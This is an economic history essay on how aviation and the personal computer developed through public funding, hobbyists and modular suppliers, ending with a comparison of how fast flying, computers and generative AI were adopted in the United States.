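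The end of the war explains the slow aircraft sales in the decade after 1917 better than the patent pool does. Katznelson and Howells cite those sales in suggesting that the pool may have depressed innovation. But when the war ended, the government cancelled more than $100 million of contracts, and total American production fell from 14,000 aircraft in 1918 to 263 in 1922. Civil production then rose from 37 aircraft in 1922 to 5,516 in 1929, with the pool still in force.

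In a 2015 review that Conversable Economist quotes, the historian Tom Crouch finds little solid evidence that the lawsuits seriously harmed American aviation and instead attributes its lag to a lack of money. Between 1908 and 1913, the German government spent $28 million on aviation. The American government spent $435,000 and ranked thirteenth in the world, behind Chile and Greece. European governments bought aircraft and engines and ran research laboratories, and donors and prize-givers added more money. American flyers were still mostly showmen who entertained crowds with old-fashioned biplanes.

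This gap in spending could explain most of the lag by itself. Nobody has shown how much the lawsuits added. Mowery accepts that the evidence makes it almost impossible to separate their effect from that of weak military demand, and Meyer finds no clear difference between American and foreign patenting that would suggest the lawsuits had an effect. The lawsuits may have discouraged some small firms, but American manufacturers received so few government orders that they would probably have fallen behind anyway.

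The patent pool lasted until 1975, when the Justice Department had it dissolved. Patents mattered much less in the industry after 1917. An airplane has thousands of parts, and a competitor can usually find a way around a patent on one of them. The armed forces could also take one company's design and pay another company to manufacture it. After the pool ended, Boeing did not patent noticeably more relative to its research spending.

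### Wind tunnels, airmail and military research

In 1915 Congress created the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), a research agency that served both the armed forces and private manufacturers. In 1927 NACA completed a wind tunnel large enough for full-sized airframes, whereas the Wrights' tunnel had held only model wings. NACA also opened an office in Paris to follow European research and hired the German aerodynamicist Max Munk, who helped design its tunnels and published widely on wings.

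Manufacturers could use NACA's results without paying for the tests. NACA engineers developed a cover for air-cooled engines that greatly reduced drag, and they did not patent it. They also demonstrated the value of retractable landing gear. The Douglas DC-3, the most successful airliner of the 1930s, had both features, along with wing shapes from NACA research. Its engines benefited from research that NACA and the military had supported. Douglas spent about $3 million developing the airplane, a figure that excludes the cost of the public research it drew on.

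NACA's funding from 1915 to 1940 totaled $81 million in 1972 dollars, less than a third of what its successor, NASA, spent on aeronautics in a single year in the late 1970s. Public research could be useful without being expensive, as long as many manufacturers could use the results.

Government also created much of the early demand for civil aircraft. The Air Mail Act of 1925 let private companies carry the mail on generous terms. Aircraft manufacturers owned many of the companies that took up the contracts, and the carriers' need for new aircraft led Boeing to design the Model 40, which carried mainly mail but also passengers. A second act, in 1930, was explicitly meant to promote better aircraft. The Post Office now paid for space on the airplane instead of the weight of the mail, so a carrier earned money even when the mail was light, and could afford a larger airplane with room for passengers.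 Carriers received extra payments for aircraft with radios, navigation equipment and multiple engines. Mowery credits the act with increasing the demand that led to the all-metal Boeing 247 and the DC-3.

American civil aircraft production rose from 342 in 1925 to 5,516 in 1929, then fell to 803 in 1932. Airmail contributed to the boom, as did rapid economic growth and Lindbergh's flight, which made aviation popular. Total investment in the industry rose from $15 million in 1926 to more than $250 million in 1929. New firms appeared, including Douglas and Lockheed, but investors also merged manufacturers into large groups. United Aircraft combined Boeing with an airline and makers of engines and propellers. In 1929 the Curtiss and Wright companies merged after years of fighting each other in court.

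From 1938 to 1978 a federal agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, controlled fares and decided which airlines could fly between states. Since airlines could not compete freely on price, they competed on service, so they wanted the newest aircraft as soon as possible. They ordered early and paid part of the price in advance, which helped manufacturers fund development. Passengers bore part of the cost. A 1977 government study estimated that deregulation would save consumers $1.4 billion to $1.8 billion a year.

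Military spending became far more important after 1940. Mowery's figures for American aircraft research and development from 1945 to 1982 add up to nearly $104 billion in 1972 dollars:

| Source of funds, 1945–82 | Amount (1972 dollars) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Military | $77.3 billion | 74.5% |
| Aircraft industry | $17.5 billion | 16.8% |
| NACA and NASA | $6.1 billion | 5.9% |
| Other federal civil aircraft research | $2.9 billion | 2.8% |

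Defense Department spending on military aircraft also benefited airliners. Boeing learned to design large jets by building bombers for the Air Force, and based its 707 airliner partly on the KC-135, a tanker that refuelled bombers in flight. By the end of 1960, Boeing had written off $165 million on the 707, while Douglas, which had no tanker programme to help cover the costs of its competing DC-8, had written off $298 million.

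The engines of the Boeing 747 also had military origins. In the 1960s the Air Force held a competition to develop an engine for a very large transport airplane, the C-5A. It wanted a high-bypass engine, in which most of the air flows around the engine's core instead of through it. This produces more thrust and uses fuel more efficiently. General Electric won, and Pratt & Whitney, which lost, went to Boeing with a proposal for an airliner larger than any before it.

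The total of $104 billion overstates how much airliners depended on public money, because most of it went on aircraft that no airline would buy. Industry paid for 42 percent of non-military aircraft research in 1946 and nearly 64 percent in 1969. Military research also became less useful to airliner manufacturers after the late 1960s, as airliners and military aircraft became less alike. Mowery nevertheless concludes that the industry would have developed very differently without governments, but in much the same way without patents. His evidence is strong for engines and large jets, where he can trace particular airliners to particular military contracts. It is harder to say how much private investors would have spent on airliners if governments had spent less.

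### Expensive to develop, cheap to fly

Douglas developed the DC-3 in the 1930s for about $3 million and the DC-8 in the late 1950s for nearly $112 million. Boeing's 747, which entered service in 1970, cost nearly $2 billion to develop, and its 787 of 2011 cost more than $20 billion, over 6,000 times as much as the DC-3. Mowery does not say which year's prices these figures use, but American consumer prices rose only about sixteenfold between 1936 and 2011, so inflation cannot account for most of the increase. He also reports that development costs grew by nearly 20 percent a year after inflation between 1930 and 1970, or roughly a thousandfold in total. Aircraft weight grew by 8.5 percent a year, or about 26-fold, so the increase in size accounts for only part of the rise in cost.

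Much of the rest came from complexity. The engines, wings, electronics and hydraulics of an airliner affect one another in ways that engineers find hard to predict, and mistakes can be disastrous. The British company De Havilland introduced the first jet airliner, the Comet, in 1952. Repeated changes in cabin pressure weakened the metal of the fuselage, several aircraft crashed, and the company had to withdraw the model in 1954. The Comet did not return to the market until 1958, the year Boeing's larger 707 entered service. Boeing tried to reduce the commercial risk by consulting many airlines before it settled on a design. It produced at least nine designs for the 727 over two and a half years, and spent nearly six years defining the 767.

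The cost of flying one seat one mile fell tenfold between 1933 and 1970. The DC-3 cost nearly 50 percent less to run per seat-mile than the Ford Trimotor of a decade earlier, and it made up more than 86 percent of deliveries to the main American domestic airlines from 1936 to 1941. Mowery estimates that carrying the American domestic passengers of 1983 in DC-3s would have cost about $24 billion in 1972 dollars, rather than the actual $5.8 billion. He offers the estimate only as an illustration, since airports could not have handled so many small airplanes and higher fares would have deterred some passengers.

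Most of these savings came after a new type of airliner entered service. For two-engine airliners, the cost per seat-mile fell from 7.5 cents in 1933 to 2.2 cents in 1956. Douglas more than halved the DC-8's cost per seat-mile by lengthening the fuselage, which raised its capacity from 123 seats to 251, and by improving the engines and wings to match. User innovation also contributed, though the users were airlines with fleets of jets. They learned from experience that jet engines needed fewer complete overhauls than piston engines, and manufacturers then redesigned the engines so that mechanics could service one section at a time.

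Larger and more efficient airplanes cost more to design but less to fly per seat, and manufacturers could spread the cost of a design over many sales. If a company spends $2 billion developing an airliner and sells 50, each sale has to recover $40 million of that cost. If it sells 1,000, each has to recover $2 million. By most estimates, the cost of building each airplane also falls by as much as 20 percent every time total output doubles, because manufacturers improve with practice. If the hundredth airplane cost $10 million, the two-hundredth might cost $8 million and the four-hundredth $6.4 million. A new competitor would have to sell its first airplanes against a rival's four-hundredth, and would also need a worldwide network to supply parts and repairs.

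Even large, established companies struggled. In the early 1970s, technical problems with a new Rolls-Royce engine delayed Lockheed's L-1011 airliner so badly that both companies needed government rescues. Since the 1990s, only Boeing and Airbus have made large airliners for the world market. Embraer, one of the few successful newcomers to airliner manufacturing, started in 1969 with support from Brazil's military government. It sold many of its first airplanes to the Brazilian armed forces and has kept to smaller airliners. Smaller firms and amateurs could still build small aircraft, and amateurs still do.

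## How hobbyists and small firms made the personal computer, 1966–1985

Unlike aviation, which passed from amateurs to large firms, computing began with large organisations. In the mid-1960s hardly anyone outside governments, universities and companies had a computer. The PDP-8, a minicomputer that Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) released in 1965, was the machine amateurs most wanted to imitate. It was small and cheap by the standards of the day, but it still cost around $10,000 in the early 1970s.

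In 1966 Stephen Gray, an editor at the trade magazine Electronics, founded the Amateur Computer Society for people who wanted to build a computer at home. Its main activity was a newsletter that Gray typed himself. By spring 1967 the society had 70 members, some of whom worked at IBM, General Electric, Bell Labs or MIT (*ACS Newsletter*, 1967). Despite these jobs, they were amateurs in the same sense as the early aviators.

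### Two working machines

Gray sent the members a questionnaire in November 1967. Few returned it, and the next issue of the *ACS Newsletter* (1968) reported only two finished computers. On average, those who replied had been working on their computers for two years and had spent $650, though most had no complete machine. They expected the eventual cost to average $1,100, excluding one member who expected to spend over $10,000.

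The two who finished had each taken about a year. Jim Sutherland used circuit boards and memory from old industrial control systems that his employer, Westinghouse, no longer wanted. His computer was seven feet long and six feet high, and he expected to spend ten years programming it. Hans Ellenberger, in Switzerland, built a desktop machine with so little memory that it was really a calculator. The parts cost about $345, and he tried to sell the machine for $1,380, more than most Swiss buyers could afford. Ellenberger concluded that amateurs could hardly compete with commercial manufacturers, and that any amateur who managed to would soon be working for one.

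Most members planned to use core memory, which stores each bit in a tiny magnetic ring. Gray recalled in Creative Computing (1984) that this was the hardest part of the computer to get working, and few members succeeded. Affordable chips barely existed, so an amateur had to wire together many separate components. Gray also noticed that most members who had made progress held technical degrees. Amateur computing lacked the many published circuits that beginners in amateur radio could copy.

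The society gave its members much of what Octave Chanute had given early aviation. Members in several countries shared their results, and Gray passed their questions on. When one member could not work out how to turn teletype characters into binary numbers, Gray printed an appeal for help. But a glider needed only wood, wire and cloth, whereas a computer needed parts that were too expensive or too unreliable for nearly everyone in the society, and sharing information could not solve that problem.

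Falling chip prices made the first kits possible in 1971. John Blankenbaker, who had worked on computers since the 1950s, sold the Kenbak-1 for $750. It had 256 bytes of memory and ran about 1,000 instructions a second. Owners entered programs with switches and read results from a row of lights. Blankenbaker sold 44. *From ACS to Altair* explains that hobbyists wanted something like a PDP-8, but the Kenbak-1 was far less capable and could not practically be expanded.

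### A chip designed for a calculator

Earlier hobbyists had helped start the industry that made the part computer hobbyists needed. *Disintermediation* (Langlois, 2021) traces the electronics firms south of San Francisco to amateur radio enthusiasts there between the world wars. Some of them started firms that made vacuum tubes and other components and grew large on defence contracts during the Second World War and the Korean War. Transistor companies later settled in the same area. Langlois considers military money crucial to the rise of Silicon Valley, but also credits its many small component makers and how easily engineers could leave to start new firms. California, unlike Massachusetts, did not enforce contracts that barred employees from joining or founding a competitor.

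Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore left one of these companies, Fairchild Semiconductor, to found Intel in 1968. The next year Busicom, a Japanese electronics firm, asked Intel for a set of special-purpose chips for a calculator. Ted Hoff, the engineer in charge, thought the design would be as complicated as a minicomputer but less capable. He suggested a single general-purpose processor that software could adapt to different tasks. By 1971 Intel had a working version of this chip, the 4004 microprocessor, which handled four bits of data at a time. The 8080, which followed in 1974, handled eight and could use 64 kilobytes of memory.

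Nobody at Intel had set out to supply home computers. More than 90 percent of the company's revenue in 1972 came from a memory chip. But Mike Markkula, then a marketing manager there, recalls in *The Machine That Changed The World; Interview with Mike Markkula* (1992) that although the first microprocessors cost several hundred dollars, everyone could see that the price would eventually fall to a few dollars.

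The first hobby computers with microprocessors used the 8008, an earlier and weaker chip than the 8080. Nat Wadsworth, an engineer in Connecticut, could not interest his employer in the chip, so he and two colleagues designed their own computer kit, the SCELBI-8H. They advertised it in an amateur radio magazine in March 1974 for as little as $440. They received hundreds of orders but lost money on every machine. That July a graduate student, Jonathan Titus, published a design called the Mark-8 and left readers to buy most of the parts themselves. One reader, an engineering student in Texas, spent more than a year getting his Mark-8 to do everything he wanted.

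### What an Altair cost

Ed Roberts ran Micro Instrumentation and Telemetry Systems (MITS), a small firm in Albuquerque that had sold electronics for model rockets and then calculator kits. By 1974 the big chipmakers were selling calculators themselves and had driven most small competitors out of the market. MITS was $300,000 in debt. Roberts offered the magazine Popular Electronics a computer based on the new 8080. A local bank lent him another $65,000 on the strength of the promised cover story.

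Intel listed the 8080 at $360, but Roberts got it for $75 by promising to buy in bulk. According to *From ACS to Altair*, he also accepted chips with cosmetic damage. Later accounts price the resulting kit, the Altair 8800, at $379 (Langlois) or $395 (*From ACS to Altair*), but the correct figure is $397, as given in the article that launched the computer, *Altair 8800* (Roberts and Yates, 1975). The article also offers an assembled machine for $498 and a partial kit without the case, switches or power supply for $298. All three prices exclude postage. The processor made up about a fifth of the full kit's price. At Intel's list price it would have made up nine-tenths, leaving $37 for everything else.

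Roberts had promised the bank that he would sell 400 computers. Make's *the kit that launched the tech revolution* says he asked a visitor with long experience of MITS products for a forecast, and was disappointed to hear "a few hundred at most". About 4,000 orders arrived, and MITS had filled some 2,000 of them by the end of 1975.

The basic Altair had 256 bytes of memory and no keyboard or screen, so the owner entered a program by setting switches for each instruction. Running BASIC, a programming language that resembles simple English and algebra, required more equipment. MITS's *Announcing the Altair User's Club*, a mailing from the spring of 1975, lists the kit at $439, up from its earlier price. It also lists a 4,096-word memory board at $264, a board for connecting a teletype at $124 and the simplest version of BASIC at $60, for a total of $887. The teletype cost another $1,500 on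 the price list that MITS (1976) issued the following January. A working system thus cost nearly $2,400, more than five times as much as the kit, unless the owner could find a used teletype or build a cheaper terminal.

That was still far less than the price of a new minicomputer, and buyers could pay in eight monthly installments of $68.75. MITS sent a different part of the kit after each payment, with the processor last.

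### How other firms supplied the missing parts

MITS was too small to make everything its customers wanted. But Roberts and his engineers had given the Altair slots for extra circuit boards, an idea they took from minicomputers. The slots all connected to the same 100 wires, later called the S-100 bus, which carried power, data and addresses (numbers that identify a memory location or a device). Each board had a circuit that recognised its own addresses, so it responded only when the processor sent one of them. A board could therefore go into any slot, and anyone who knew what each wire did could design one without help from MITS.

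Langlois and Robertson's *Networks and innovation in a modular system* recounts how small suppliers appeared very quickly, many of them working in garages. Memory boards came first, because lack of memory was the Altair's main limitation. MITS tried to keep this business by tying the sale of BASIC to the purchase of its own memory boards, but those boards were inferior, and many customers bought memory elsewhere and copied the software.

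Competitors soon copied the computer as well. Within months, the entrepreneur Bill Millard introduced the IMSAI 8080, which accepted the same boards. His company sold about 13,000 between 1975 and 1978, several times the number of orders that had overwhelmed MITS. These machines came with CP/M, an operating system by the computer scientist Gary Kildall. CP/M controlled a floppy disk drive, so owners could save and load files quickly instead of feeding in paper tape. It also gave programmers a common set of commands for computers from different makers.

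The personal computer became a modular system largely because nobody involved had the means to build the whole machine. Langlois contrasts the small firms with the established computer companies, which did have the means. DEC and others had begun to experiment with Intel's microprocessors but did not develop them into personal computers at this stage.

### Homebrew and the argument over copying

Clubs formed around the country to share designs and software. The best known, the Homebrew Computer Club, first met on 5 March 1975 in Gordon French's garage in California, where 32 people attended. It soon outgrew the garage and moved to an auditorium at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, a physics laboratory that charged it nothing but banned sales on the premises. A news report, *Breaking 'bytes' and 'bits' together* (1976), describes members ranging from high school students to accountants,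 physicians and physicists. Lee Felsenstein, who in practice chaired the meetings, had been active in radical politics at Berkeley and hoped that personal computers would free people from control by governments and companies.

The club counted its members' machines from time to time. The figures below come from the newsletters of the Homebrew Computer Club (1976) and the Homebrew Computer Club (1977):

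| Meeting | People present | Computers running |
|---|---|---|
| 15 October 1975 | 80 | 38 |
| 7 January 1976 | at least 300 | 70 |
| 9 June 1976 | 250 | 101 |
| 19 January 1977 | about 240 | 182 |

Only two members of the Amateur Computer Society had reported finished machines. Nine years later, members of a single club had about 180. In January 1976, 28 of the club's 70 running computers were Altair 8800s. A year later, according to Langlois, members had 33 Altairs and 43 IMSAIs. The Altair's maker, which had started the market, had already lost its lead among the most enthusiastic buyers, although use of its bus was still spreading. The editor of the club's newsletter multiplied the club's ownership rate by the newsletter's 1,500 readers and estimated that they had 1,125 computers. That was probably too high, as he partly acknowledged, because people who came to meetings were more likely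 to own a computer than readers who didn't.

Members also started businesses. Gary Mahoney was dissatisfied with the boards he could buy for storing programs permanently, so he designed a better one and sold it as a $164 kit. He was a user-innovator in von Hippel's sense who became a manufacturer. Such firms still depended on the chip industry. In January 1976 many hobbyists were waiting for a display board that another small company, Processor Technology, had promised for December, because the company could not get enough of one chip.

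The same issue carried an open letter from Bill Gates, whose company then spelled its name Micro-Soft. Gates, Paul Allen and Monte Davidoff had written the first version of the Altair's BASIC in two months, then spent most of the following year improving it. They had used computer time that Gates valued at more than $40,000. Fewer than 10 percent of Altair owners had bought it, and Gates calculated that the royalties from hobbyists came to less than $2 per hour of work. He told readers that most of them stole their software, and asked who could afford to do professional work for nothing.

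The 10 percent figure does not measure copying, because owners whose Altairs lacked extra memory could not run BASIC and had no reason to buy it. MITS had also encouraged copying by tying the software to its unpopular boards. Even so, hundreds of people had told Gates that they used BASIC, and he could compare their number with the number of copies sold.

Hobbyists did write software for nothing. On the front page of the issue with Gates's letter, the editor recommended a new publication about Tiny BASIC, which explained in 19 pages how readers could write their own small version of the language. Meyer's model of tinkerers predicts this kind of sharing, and it worked for a program that one enthusiast could finish in spare evenings. Gates, however, was asking about good commercial software, which he thought took one person three years, including the dull work of finding errors and writing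 manuals. He turned out to be partly right. The programs that brought in buyers from outside the hobby over the next few years were commercial, though copying did not stop companies from writing them.

### Finished computers for people who did not build them

Three computers that did not use the S-100 bus came out in 1977 and soon outsold the ones that did. Felsenstein had believed that year that so many people had S-100 machines that rival designs were doomed. Radio Shack, a national chain of electronics shops, introduced the TRS-80 and shipped 5,000 by the end of the year. The TRS-80's processor came from Zilog, which former Intel staff had founded. Commodore put its PET in a single case with the keyboard built in. The third was the Apple II. These machines were ready to use, whereas hobbyists had mostly designed computers for people like themselves.

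Steve Wozniak, an engineer at Hewlett-Packard, designed the Apple I because he wanted a computer of his own. He chose the 6502 processor, which cost him $25, when an Intel 8080 would have cost about $175. His computer had a keyboard and could use a television as a screen. Members of the Homebrew Computer Club showed little interest in its capabilities, but friends asked for the circuit diagrams, and Steve Jobs saw a chance to sell it. Hewlett-Packard and Atari, where Jobs did contract work, both turned it down. The two men raised $1,300, partly by selling Jobs's Volkswagen bus, and formed a partnership on 1 April 1976. A computer shop ordered fifty machines.

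The Apple II followed in 1977, with a plastic case, colour graphics and BASIC stored on a chip. Jobs wanted a complete product and thought expansion slots unnecessary. Wozniak insisted on eight, and wanted outsiders to have the technical details. Buyers could therefore use the machine straight away, while other companies could add features Apple had not thought of.

Apple's revenue grew from $750,000 in fiscal 1977 to almost $8 million in 1978, $48 million in 1979, $117 million in 1980 and $983 million in 1983. *shiny and exciting vs dull and boring* (2012) argues that the original Apple II had little to do with most of this growth, and that it was overshadowed by the TRS-80, which was cheaper and available in more shops. It identifies Apple's real success as the II Plus of 1979, which had more memory, a good disk drive and a program called VisiCalc.

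Dan Bricklin and Bob Frankston wrote VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet for a personal computer, in Frankston's apartment in Massachusetts. A user could enter a company's sales and costs in a grid, change one number and see every figure that depended on it update. This gave business people with no interest in computers a reason to buy one. VisiCalc ran first on the Apple II and helped sell it, though Bricklin and Frankston had no part in making that computer. More than 700,000 copies of VisiCalc had been sold by the middle of 1984.

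### IBM and the clones

IBM, the largest computer company, usually designed and made its own parts. In July 1980 William Lowe told its senior managers that the company could not produce a personal computer "within the culture of IBM" and would have to buy one. They did not want to put IBM's name on another company's machine, so they let Lowe assemble a small team in Florida, free of the usual approvals, and gave him a year to bring a computer to market.

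Philip Estridge, who took over the project, owned an Apple II and wanted the new computer to be as easy to expand. The team based the computer's bus on the S-100 and invited outside companies to bid to supply parts. IBM's own factories could also bid, and some won contracts, including one for the keyboard. When an IBM plant in Colorado could not make good enough disk drives, Estridge bought them from Tandon. Intel supplied the processor, the 8088. Microsoft bought an operating system from another Seattle firm, finished it and supplied it to IBM, but kept the right to license it to other manufacturers under the name MS-DOS.

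The IBM PC went on sale in August 1981. By 1983 IBM was selling 670,000 a year, slightly more computers than Apple sold, and earning $2.7 billion from them. Much of what IBM's team bought from other companies came from the hobby market. Microsoft, one of the suppliers, had started with BASIC for the Altair. ComputerLand, one of the two retail chains that sold the PC, belonged to Bill Millard, who had made the IMSAI.

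Other manufacturers could buy the same parts and operating system as IBM, but not the BIOS, a small program that lets the operating system communicate with the hardware. IBM published the BIOS code under copyright and successfully sued the first companies that copied it. The Texas start-up Compaq and other companies then wrote programs that did the same job with different code. IBM's market share fell sharply from the middle of 1985, and in 1986 other companies made more than half of the IBM-compatible computers sold.

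By the mid-1980s almost anyone could assemble a PC from standard parts. Langlois and Robertson cite a 1986 estimate that doing so took two hours and added only $10 to the machine's cost. Small workshops undercut the famous brands with PCs built from Taiwanese circuit boards, Japanese memory chips and American hard disks. No such trade could develop in airliners, because their parts are much harder to design separately.

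### Did outside suppliers make the difference?

Langlois (1992) argues in *External Economies and Economic Progress* that the most successful microcomputers were the ones that relied most on outside suppliers and let their users do the same, and that the worst failures came when companies depended on their own capabilities. Apple, for example, bought its disk drives, memory chips and monitors from other firms, and for a time even paid a contractor to run its payroll.

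Langlois and Robertson explain why outside suppliers might have this advantage. In the 1970s nobody knew what people would do with a small computer, so it helped that many firms could try different ideas at once. Suppliers could also concentrate on whichever part was limiting the machines. Customers chose their own combinations, so one basic machine could serve an accountant, a novelist or a child who wanted to play games.

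Langlois and Robertson's main counterexample is DEC, which developed a personal computer called the Professional in the early 1980s. DEC made every part except the hard disk and the power cord, based the operating system on its own minicomputer software, and paid little attention to what other companies had to offer. The Professional won design awards but sold badly, and DEC lost about $900 million on its desktop computers. Texas Instruments, the competitor that Apple and other early makers had feared most, also failed, with a business computer that was not fully compatible with IBM's. Langlois and Robertson use these cases to answer the objection that IBM succeeded because of its name, since DEC and Texas Instruments were also well known.

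The evidence suggests that openness helped most when a company also offered a complete machine that ordinary buyers could use, which is a somewhat narrower conclusion than Langlois's. DEC and Texas Instruments both sold machines that could not run much of the software people wanted, and they might have failed for that reason even if they had bought every component from outside. The S-100 computers were more open than the Apple II, but they lost to it, as well as to the TRS-80 and the PET, which had their own operating systems.

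The PC's open system did not spread profits evenly. Langlois explains that when parts are interchangeable, a company earns high profits only if it controls a part for which customers have no good alternative. In the PC, those parts were increasingly Intel's processor and Microsoft's operating system. IBM had asked for a second manufacturer of the processor so that it would not depend entirely on Intel, but it took no similar precaution with Microsoft.

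### Garages, employers and investors

Wozniak designed the Apple I and soldered its parts together in his cubicle at Hewlett-Packard. In the popular history, he and Jobs invented the personal computer in a garage, and even Langlois describes them assembling circuit boards there. But in an interview quoted in Engadget's *Wozniak* (2014), Wozniak calls the garage "a bit of a myth" and says they did no design, prototyping or manufacturing in it. In remarks reported by Gizmodo, he says they took finished machines to the garage, got them working and drove them to the shop that paid for them.

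Hewlett-Packard unintentionally supported the Apple I, which it declined to sell, because Wozniak's salary and workplace there made it easier for him to spend his nights on the project. The support makes the start-up look less independent, although the Apple I was not a corporate product, since nobody at Hewlett-Packard had asked for it.

Apple's growth depended on far more money than its founders' original $1,300. Markkula, who had left Intel at 32, joined Apple before it introduced the Apple II. EBSCO reports that he put in at least $91,000, and by some estimates as much as $250,000. He also arranged bank credit and raised more than $500,000 from venture capitalists. Even at the lowest estimate of his own investment, that money and the venture capital came to more than 450 times the original $1,300, not counting the bank credit.

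According to Ouyang (2024, *Laine Nooney, The Apple II Age*), the historian Laine Nooney argues in *The Apple II Age* (2023) that genius was not the reason computers became personal. Investors "were already there" when the hobby began, and Apple intended the Apple II as a commercial product. Software, from VisiCalc to games and programs for printing greeting cards, made people want it at home or at work. On this view, the history of the personal computer is mainly about its users, most of whom never built or programmed anything.

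Nooney's account is persuasive about the years after 1977, when hobbyists alone could not have provided the customers or the money. It explains less about 1974 and 1975. Roberts borrowed from a bank, but no venture capitalist backed the Altair, and people bought it because they wanted a computer to tinker with, even though it had almost no software. Without those customers, the makers of memory boards and disk systems would have had nobody to sell to.

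Engineers outside the hobby also built small computers around microprocessors. In 1973 a French company, R2E, delivered the Micral N to an agricultural research institute. It used the same Intel chip as the SCELBI and the Mark-8 and cost about $2,000, a fifth as much as a PDP-8. R2E's engineers had left an employer that did not want to use the chip, but they sold to laboratories and factories rather than to enthusiasts. Even without hobbyists, cheap microprocessors would probably have led to cheap office computers eventually. Hobbyists added a market for machines that had no practical use yet, several years before an established computer company took personal computers seriously.

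### The last advanced hardware from hobbyists?

*From ACS to Altair* claims that no advanced hardware has come from hobbyists since then. That claim depends on the cost of developing new chips, which someone has to pay before selling any products. If the Altair had needed its own chip, at a hypothetical development cost of $10 million, each of its roughly 4,000 buyers would have had to contribute $2,500, more than six times the price of the kit. Intel could sell the 8080 cheaply because it had many other customers. Roberts only needed money to buy chips, and a $65,000 loan was enough to start.

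Small firms could buy chips cheaply, but their suppliers could still become their competitors. MITS had learned this in the calculator business, when chipmakers began selling finished calculators. Commodore instead took over a chipmaker, MOS Technology, which made the processor in its PET. The hobbyists of 1975 benefited from a short period when chipmakers sold powerful processors to anyone and did not yet compete with the buyers.

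The barrier has been higher for hobbyists than for small firms in general. Zilog and MOS Technology both began as start-ups and designed processors that competed with those of much larger companies, but their founders were experienced engineers from Intel and Motorola, not hobbyists. Hobbyists could still develop hardware from parts that were already on sale. One reader of *From ACS to Altair* offers the LED flashlight as a later exception to its rule. Enthusiasts built early ones in basements and garages without having to make the LEDs themselves. A few then ordered small production runs from Chinese factories, and big companies followed.

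## How fast people took up flying, personal computers and generative AI

About 4,000 people ordered an Altair in 1975. In August 2000, more than 25 years later, a Census Bureau survey found for the first time that most American households had a computer. That was 19 years after the IBM PC came out in 1981. Estimates of how fast a technology spread depend on which product is the starting point and on what is measured, whether people who have ever used the technology, people who use it regularly, or hours of use.

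### Flying

Air travel spread slowly. Airlines for America (2018), the trade group of the leading US airlines, reports that 63 percent of Americans had flown at least once by 1977, 74 years after the Wrights' first powered flight. Only 25 percent flew that year. Some years earlier, Time's *Come Fly with Me* reported that eight in ten had never flown, and airlines thought they could never win over three of those eight.

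Most people did not take up flying quickly when it became cheaper. The cost of flying a seat one mile had fallen tenfold by 1970, yet according to AirlineRatings' *Almost half of Americans now fly* (2017), only 21 percent of Americans flew in 1971. A trade group's chief economist credits much of the later growth to deregulation.

Surveys of who has "ever flown" count a person for life after a single trip. The Christian Science Monitor's *More Americans Put On Wings* (1990) reports that 78 percent of adults had flown by 1989 but only 35 percent flew that year, and 6 percent of those fliers took 41 percent of the trips. The share who had flown within a year first passed half in 2024, according to Airlines for America's *More Than Half of Americans Reported Taking at Least One Airline Trip* (2025).

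### Computers at home and at work

*Computer Use in the United States* (Kominski, 1988) gives the Census Bureau's first national figures, for October 1984. At that time, 8.2 percent of households had a computer, and about 70 percent of those had acquired it in 1983 or 1984. Only 53 percent of adults with a computer at home used it. *Home Computers and Internet Use in the United States* (Newburger, 2001) puts household ownership at 22.8 percent in 1993 and 51.0 percent in August 2000.

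Computers spread sooner at work. In 1984, 24.6 percent of workers used one in their jobs, though some probably used terminals connected to larger machines. The share was 45.8 percent in 1993 and 49.8 percent in 1997 (Kominski and Newburger, *Access Denied*, 1999), and 53.5 percent in 2001 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Computer and Internet Use at Work in 2001*, 2002). Growth slowed as the share approached half, because service, craft and labouring jobs involved little computer work.

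### Generative AI

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming run a quarterly national survey of American workers aged 18 to 64. Their *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026) reports that 33.3 percent used generative AI for their jobs in the third quarter of 2024 and 45.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, Gallup also finds that use at work is rising, but Hartley and colleagues find that it is falling. The Lab puts use for any purpose at 62 percent in May 2026. Nearly 90 percent of these users use AI every week, but only a quarter use it every day.

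Companies report less AI use than workers do. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds from a Census Bureau survey that 18 percent of firms were using AI between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighted by employment, the figure is 32 percent, because large firms use AI more. Of the firms using AI, 57 percent used it in three or fewer business functions, such as sales. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026) compares the 18 percent with a figure of about 41 percent for workers in late 2025. Both figures can be right, since most firms are small and employees can use chatbots at work even if their company has not adopted AI.

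The table dates each American figure from two products, an early one and a later one that reached a wider market. For flying, these are the Wrights' 1903 airplane and the 1936 DC-3. For computers, they are the Altair of January 1975 and the IBM PC of August 1981. For generative AI, they are GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI offered to developers in June 2020, and ChatGPT, which it released to the public in November 2022.

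| Measure | Level and date | Years from early product | Years from later product |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who had ever flown | 63% (1977) | 74 | 41 |
| People who had flown within a year | over 50% (2024) | 121 | 88 |
| Households with a computer | 51.0% (August 2000) | 26 | 19 |
| Workers using a computer at work | 49.8% (October 1997) | 23 | 16 |
| Workers using generative AI for work | 45.2% (second quarter of 2026) | 6 | 3½ |
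| People using generative AI for any purpose | 62% (May 2026) | 6 | 3½ |

### How the measure changes the answer

By October 1984, three years and two months after the IBM PC went on sale, 24.6 percent of workers used a computer at work. At the same point after ChatGPT's release, in early 2026, 43.4 percent used generative AI for work, about 1.8 times the share for computers.

Computers took nearly ten years after the Altair to reach 24.6 percent of workers. Generative AI passed that level at most about four years after GPT-3, a little more than twice as fast. GPT-3 is a fairer starting point than ChatGPT for this comparison because the Altair was a kit for enthusiasts. Counted from ChatGPT, generative AI passed that level within two years, more than five times as fast.

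Comparing hours of use instead of numbers of users could reverse the result. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, which uses the same survey by Bick and colleagues, reports that workers used generative AI in 6.3 percent of all work hours in the second quarter of 2026. Since 45.2 percent of workers used it, the average user spent about 14 percent of their work time using it, or five and a half hours in a 40-hour week. Computers would have matched that 6.3 percent in 1984 if the 24.6 percent of workers who used them had averaged about ten hours a week. The Census Bureau counted users, not hours, but a clerk who typed or entered data on a computer could easily have spent longer than that. If the average user did, computers took up a larger share of work hours in 1984 than generative AI did in 2026.

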